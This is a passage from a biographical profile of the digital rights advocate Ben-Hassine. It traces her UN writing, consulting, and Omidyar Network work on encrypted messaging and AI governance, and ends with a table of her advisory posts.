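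She wrote about American policy when she thought it would affect the region. In December 2017 the US communications regulator decided to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. In a second op-ed for The New Arab, she argued that putting business interests ahead of users would legitimize Arab governments that did the same.

### The United Nations

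Her UN work is much harder to trace than the ID campaign. Her staff page describes her as "engaging on and advocating for" digital rights within UN institutions, and Digital Arabia Network calls her a regular contributor to UN processes on human rights and technology. Neither profile mentions a session in Geneva, a resolution or a statement she delivered. The work is plausible for someone in her post, but these descriptions are too general to assess its results.

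Ben-Hassine's clearest contribution is the article *Government Policy for the Internet Must Be Rights-Based and User-Centred*, which the United Nations published in its magazine, the UN Chronicle, on 21 December 2018. The issue, *New Technologies* (2018), also included articles on the ethics of AI and on international cooperation in the age of AI.

She argued that an attack on privacy becomes an attack on speech. When law enforcement could get people's data without human rights safeguards, it became easier to criminalize expression and censor critics, and people who saw this happening grew afraid and censored themselves. Meanwhile, she argued, governments were using new laws to suppress dissent. After the 2011 uprisings, many had expected the internet to be a platform for free expression and activism, but she believed that this optimism was now reversing. She wanted governments to base their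 laws and policies on fundamental rights as more of life became digital.

The ID bill is a good example of the first step. By her account, the version that left the committee in July 2017 gave the police and security agencies broad access to everyone's data. The arrests she had collected for *The Crime of Speech* fit less well, because the authorities could read Yassine Ayari's Facebook posts or Jamal Ayoub's article without access to private data. Weak privacy matters more to people who write anonymously or in private messages, and to those who decide not to write at all and so never appear in a list of arrests.

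## Consulting, Omidyar Network and advisory posts

Ben-Hassine worked as a consultant for at most two years between leaving Access Now and joining Omidyar Network. She was still at Access Now in December 2018 and had almost certainly started at Omidyar Network by December 2020.

### Consulting

Her profiles name four organizations from these years but give no dates for them. The only clue to their order is how the profiles changed over time.

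According to an older Omidyar Network staff profile, she managed an open innovation challenge on financial inclusion at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries. An open innovation challenge invites outsiders to compete to solve a published problem. Financial inclusion means access to accounts, payments and credit for people whom banks don't serve. The profile doesn't name the challenge or its winners, so the results are hard to trace.

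Her work for the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights was closer to her earlier research. She consulted for the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to investigate and report on the subject. A World Economic Forum profile from her time at the IFC suggests that she did this shortly before she started there.

The same profile lists UNESCO among several organizations she advised on open data, transparency, and gender and technology. It doesn't show which topics she advised each organization on, and some of this advice may date from her years at Access Now.

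Least is known about her time at the Hague Institute for Innovation of Law, which looks for ways to help ordinary people prevent or resolve legal problems. It works with justice ministries, courts and community leaders, and Just Peace The Hague's *The Hague Institute for Innovation of Law* lists Tunisia among its eight programme countries. Ben-Hassine's knowledge of Tunisian institutions would have been useful there, but her profiles give only the employer's name. The institute does not appear in the profile she used while at the IFC, only in later ones.

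### How Omidyar Network works

Omidyar Network says it had committed more than $1.9 billion to its causes by March 2026 (Omidyar Network, 2026). It gives grants and contracts like other foundations, but it can also invest for profit. On generative AI, for instance, it planned to fund audit methods and open-source infrastructure, and to invest in ventures that put the technology to public use. It also funds policy proposals and advocacy campaigns on subjects including privacy, competition and workers' rights, so some of its money goes to the kind of work Ben-Hassine used to do.

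Programme officers run a funder's grants. They study a field, decide which part of it money could change, and look for organizations able to do the work. They recommend how much each should get and for what purpose. Senior staff or a board usually make the final decision on large grants.

As an advocate in the ID campaign, Ben-Hassine asked members of parliament to reject a bill and later to amend it, and anyone could compare the amendments with her requests. A programme officer's decisions are harder to see from outside, because the grantee does the arguing and gets most of the credit.

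A 2021 dispute over WhatsApp shows how Ben-Hassine's role had changed since Access Now, where she had campaigned herself. The company had told users to accept a new privacy policy or lose some of the app's functions. Her team at Omidyar Network quickly funded Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, to campaign against the plan. Public Citizen mobilized about three dozen organizations, and 28 groups signed a letter to WhatsApp's owner, Facebook. Omidyar Network's *Collective victories toward a safer digital future and charting the path ahead* (2023) counts the campaign as a success but does not report whether the company gave way.

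### Private messaging

Ben-Hassine joined Omidyar Network as a principal on the Responsible Technology team and led its work on private messaging. The earliest sign of her there is the organization's unsigned essay *Can encrypted messaging be safe, inclusive, and respect human rights?* (2 December 2020). The writer is a human rights attorney who had joined to lead work on encrypted messaging, which fits Ben-Hassine and probably nobody else on the staff.

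Encrypted messaging services scramble each message so that only the sender and the recipients can read it. The essay described encryption as a precondition for privacy and free expression online, and called the debate over whether to have it a "non-starter". But it blamed messaging platforms for harms including lynch mobs in India, election disinformation in Brazil and the spread of child abuse. It argued that the companies made money from the platforms while ignoring these harms.

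As a remedy, it proposed that companies give researchers, civil society groups and governments selected information about how people use their services, such as the number of users in each area, the times of peak use, and metadata on how information travels (data such as a message's time and recipients, but not its content). The companies would aggregate the figures so that nobody could identify an individual.

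Aggregation works well for user numbers and peak times. It protects people less well when used to study how a rumour spreads, because a company must first record who forwarded what to whom. Police or hackers could then go after those records, and Ben-Hassine had raised a similar objection to a central ID database in Tunisia. Omidyar Network replied in its 2023 article that many platforms already collect huge amounts of such information and use it to design features and attract advertisers. That is a fair point about some companies, but it doesn't justify others starting to collect the information.

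She may have defended the idea at greater length in a WIRED article called "Metadata From Encrypted Messages Can Keep People Safe". Omidyar Network's reading list on messaging includes the article without naming its author, and Library Futures lists WIRED among the outlets that have published her.

### Why companies can't do it alone

In April 2021 she spoke on a panel at the World Economic Forum's Global Technology Governance Summit. Cheney (2021) covered her remarks for Devex, a news site on international development, in *Tech companies can’t make tech more trustworthy on their own, expert says*, and identified her as a principal at Omidyar Network. The article is the first firmly dated record of her in that job.

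Ben-Hassine began by distinguishing trusted technology from trustworthy technology. People may rely on an app every day without knowing whether it deserves their confidence. Researchers need company data to find out, and she wanted them to have better access to it without compromising users' privacy. She also called for more research into which measures against online harms work, if any.

She then asked technology companies to give up "extractive" business models, which turn personal data into profit while harming users' privacy and dignity. She also asked them to give researchers and civil society groups, from poor countries as well as rich ones, a part in governing the technology. She complained that mostly white men in California had developed much of it and that their values had spread with it to the rest of the world. She thought that working groups that executives could block would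 not be enough, and that users should have control and ownership.

She did not expect companies to do any of this unprompted, so she suggested that governments could regulate advertising, require companies to disclose how information travels, and find ways to curtail harmful information. She said that treating the whole problem as one for the industry to solve did society "a really big disservice".

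The argument about incentives is strong, because a company that earns money from personal data has little reason to collect less of it or to give researchers evidence that its product does harm. Her appeal to governments is harder to reconcile with her own research, because a duty to curtail harmful information could easily become another of the broad laws she criticized in *The Crime of Speech*. Rules on advertising and disclosure carry less of this risk because they apply to companies and not to the people who post. Cheney's report doesn't mention any safeguard Ben-Hassine proposed against abuse by governments.

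### The $10 million programme

By January 2022 her position had shifted, at least in emphasis, away from controlling content. Omidyar Network's *Keeping misinformation, hate, and violence from going viral* (2022) announced a commitment of $10 million over several years to make private messaging more trustworthy, and quoted Ben-Hassine as the organization's spokesperson. She said the best solutions lay in addressing platforms' "suboptimal design choices", and that censoring content soon raised questions about privacy and free speech.

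Design matters more on encrypted services because the company cannot read the messages. To remove a false story, it would have to weaken the encryption or scan messages on the user's phone. It can limit group size or how many times a user may forward a message without reading the message, but such limits slow a call to strike or a flood warning as much as a hoax.

The programme's main publication was Omidyar Network's *Beyond Encryption*, which asked companies to keep encryption, slow the spread of messages and disclose more about risks. It called Messenger, Signal, Telegram, WeChat and WhatsApp "objectively unsafe" as then designed. Signal fits poorly on that list. It is run by a non-profit and carries no advertising, so the complaint about profit hardly applies, and it keeps very little user data that it could share with researchers.

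It isn't clear how much of this was Ben-Hassine's own thinking. Her quoted sentence about design choices also appears almost word for word in Omidyar Network's statement on messaging. She may have written the statement, or a communications team may have drafted both. *Beyond Encryption* is best treated as the organization's report, on a subject she was responsible for.

Omidyar Network had awarded nearly $3 million of the money by then. It named two new grants in the announcement:

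- Meedan, a non-profit that builds software for journalists and fact-checkers, received $500,000 to expand two projects, one of them against health misinformation.
- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, received $537,360 to research how hateful and extremist groups behave on closed and encrypted platforms.

Both fell within the area she led, though the announcement does not name the staff who chose them. Other partners included Africa Check, the Carnegie Endowment's working group on encryption and several American universities. A gift from the Responsible Technology team paid for workshops at Stanford on reducing harm on encrypted services. The Stanford Internet Observatory kept "backdoors", ways for police to read encrypted messages, off the agenda because decades of argument about them had produced little progress. The 2020 essay had likewise set aside the debate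 over whether to encrypt.

By November 2023 the organization could cite considerable public attention. Samuel Woolley's Propaganda Research Lab at the University of Texas, one of its grantees, shared research with John Oliver's television show *Last Week Tonight* for an episode on misinformation in immigrant communities. More than 8 million people watched the episode. Woolley also testified before Congress, and large newspapers covered the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's research.

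These results come from the funder's own account and are mostly about publicity. The programme was meant to change how messaging platforms work, but the 2023 article mentions no platform that changed as a result. Three years may be too short for that, and the funding was small compared with the budgets of the companies the programme was meant to influence.

### Director of Programs and Policy

Ben-Hassine became a director around the middle of 2024. The Integrity Institute's *Get To Know Our New Interim ED and New Board Members*, written around 2024, still called her a principal. By 10 September 2024 she was speaking as a director.

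Her full title is Director of Programs and Policy. In July 2026 the World Economic Forum described her as leading Omidyar Network's strategy and portfolio on online safety and on global technology and AI governance. Her current staff page describes her work more narrowly, as support for "a safe, trustworthy, and private social internet", and does not mention AI. Tech Policy Press, a website on technology and democracy, still used that description in August 2026. The staff page text probably predates the expansion of her portfolio. On 27 August 2026 TIME included her in its list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

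Her clearest statement on AI in her own name is from September 2024, when Omidyar Network joined Partnership on AI, a non-profit in which companies, researchers and civil society groups develop guidance on AI. In Omidyar Network's *Partnership on AI welcomes Demos, Ingka Group* (2024), she said her organization was focused on "democratizing access to AI, increasing accountability and competition", and that she hoped the two bodies would work together so that AI benefited people and society. She also raised accountability on the Devex panel, but in this statement she was speaking for her employer and didn't mention any particular law, company or risk.

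Omidyar Network itself was more specific in July 2025, when it responded to the White House's AI Action Plan, a federal policy programme that favoured light regulation. Omidyar Network (2025) welcomed the plan's support for open-source models and public research infrastructure but rejected its premise that regulation stifles innovation. It also criticized the lack of rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. It wanted Congress to pass comprehensive AI legislation and states to remain free to try their own approaches until then. The statement covers Ben-Hassine's subject but is unsigned, so it can't be attributed to her.

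AI has also become a larger part of the organization's work. The Republic, a US newspaper, reported in March 2026 that the organization had put together a $30 million portfolio on generative AI, three times what it had committed to messaging. That month Michele Jawando, a lawyer and former Google executive who had been the organization's president, succeeded Mike Kubzansky as chief executive. Jawando told the newspaper that responsible AI should not be "just one company's mantra" and that what was missing was a public framework for governing it. Ben-Hassine had said much the same about technology in general five years earlier.

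She remained in her post after the change of leadership, according to the profiles from July and August. Nothing suggests that she had left by December 2026.

### Advisory posts

Alongside her job, Ben-Hassine has held several unpaid or part-time posts. The table gives their status as of December 2026, as far as can be established.

| Body | Role | What the body does | Current? |
|---|---|---|---|
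| World Economic Forum, Global Future Council on Human Rights and the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Member, then co-chair | Brought outside experts together to advise the Forum on technology and human rights | No |
| World Economic Forum, Global Future Council on Data Policy | Member | Did the same for rules on data | No |
| Freedom Online Coalition Advisory Network | Member | Advises a coalition of governments that supports internet freedom | No |
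| Council on Foreign Relations | Term member | US think tank and membership organization on foreign policy | Listed in August 2026 |
| Integrity Institute | Board member from 2024 | Think tank for people who work on safety at social media companies | Apparently not |
| Partnership on AI, Safety-Critical AI Steering Committee | Member | Guides a programme on preventing accidents and misuse of AI | Unclear |
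| Library Futures | Advisory board member | Campaigns for libraries' rights to own and lend digital works | Listed in June 2026 |
| First Amendment Coalition | Board member from 2025 | Defends free speech and access to government information in the US | Probably |

Term membership of the Council on Foreign Relations is for younger professionals and lasts five years. Ben-Hassine was already a term member when she was a principal, so her term may be nearly over.

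The World Economic Forum still listed Ben-Hassine's seat on the Integrity Institute's board in July 2026, but by November the institute's *About Us* no longer included her among the directors. She may have left well before July, since old posts tend to stay on profiles until somebody removes them.

Her post on the AI steering committee is the most relevant to her present work and the hardest to confirm. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI. Omidyar Network had joined it years before the 2024 announcement, so the earlier membership had presumably lapsed.

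The safety programme began as a working group in May 2018. Partnership on AI's *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco* names its co-chairs as Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, where Ben-Hassine had been a fellow. The group's charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), lists questions about who gets to define a technology as safe, how developers choose the values they build into it, how users and regulators should influence those choices, and whether anyone can measure safety well enough to know when developers have achieved it. The questions about users and regulators are close to those Ben-Hassine raised in her Devex remarks.

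The programme has since helped launch the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and built SafeLife, a simulated environment for training AI agents to avoid needless damage. In 2021 it published six recommendations for researchers on anticipating harm before releasing their work. According to Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI*, Meta cited them when it released its language model OPT-175B. The citation shows Meta's researchers knew of the recommendations, but it is weak evidence that the recommendations changed the release. Partnership on AI cannot make companies follow its guidance, so her 2021 complaint about working groups that executives can block could apply to it too.

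Partnership on AI's page on the programme does not list the steering committee's members. The only source for her membership is the World Economic Forum profile, which also still listed her Integrity Institute seat. Her membership is plausible because Omidyar Network is a partner and she spoke for it when it joined, but her dates on the committee and her contribution to its work are unknown.
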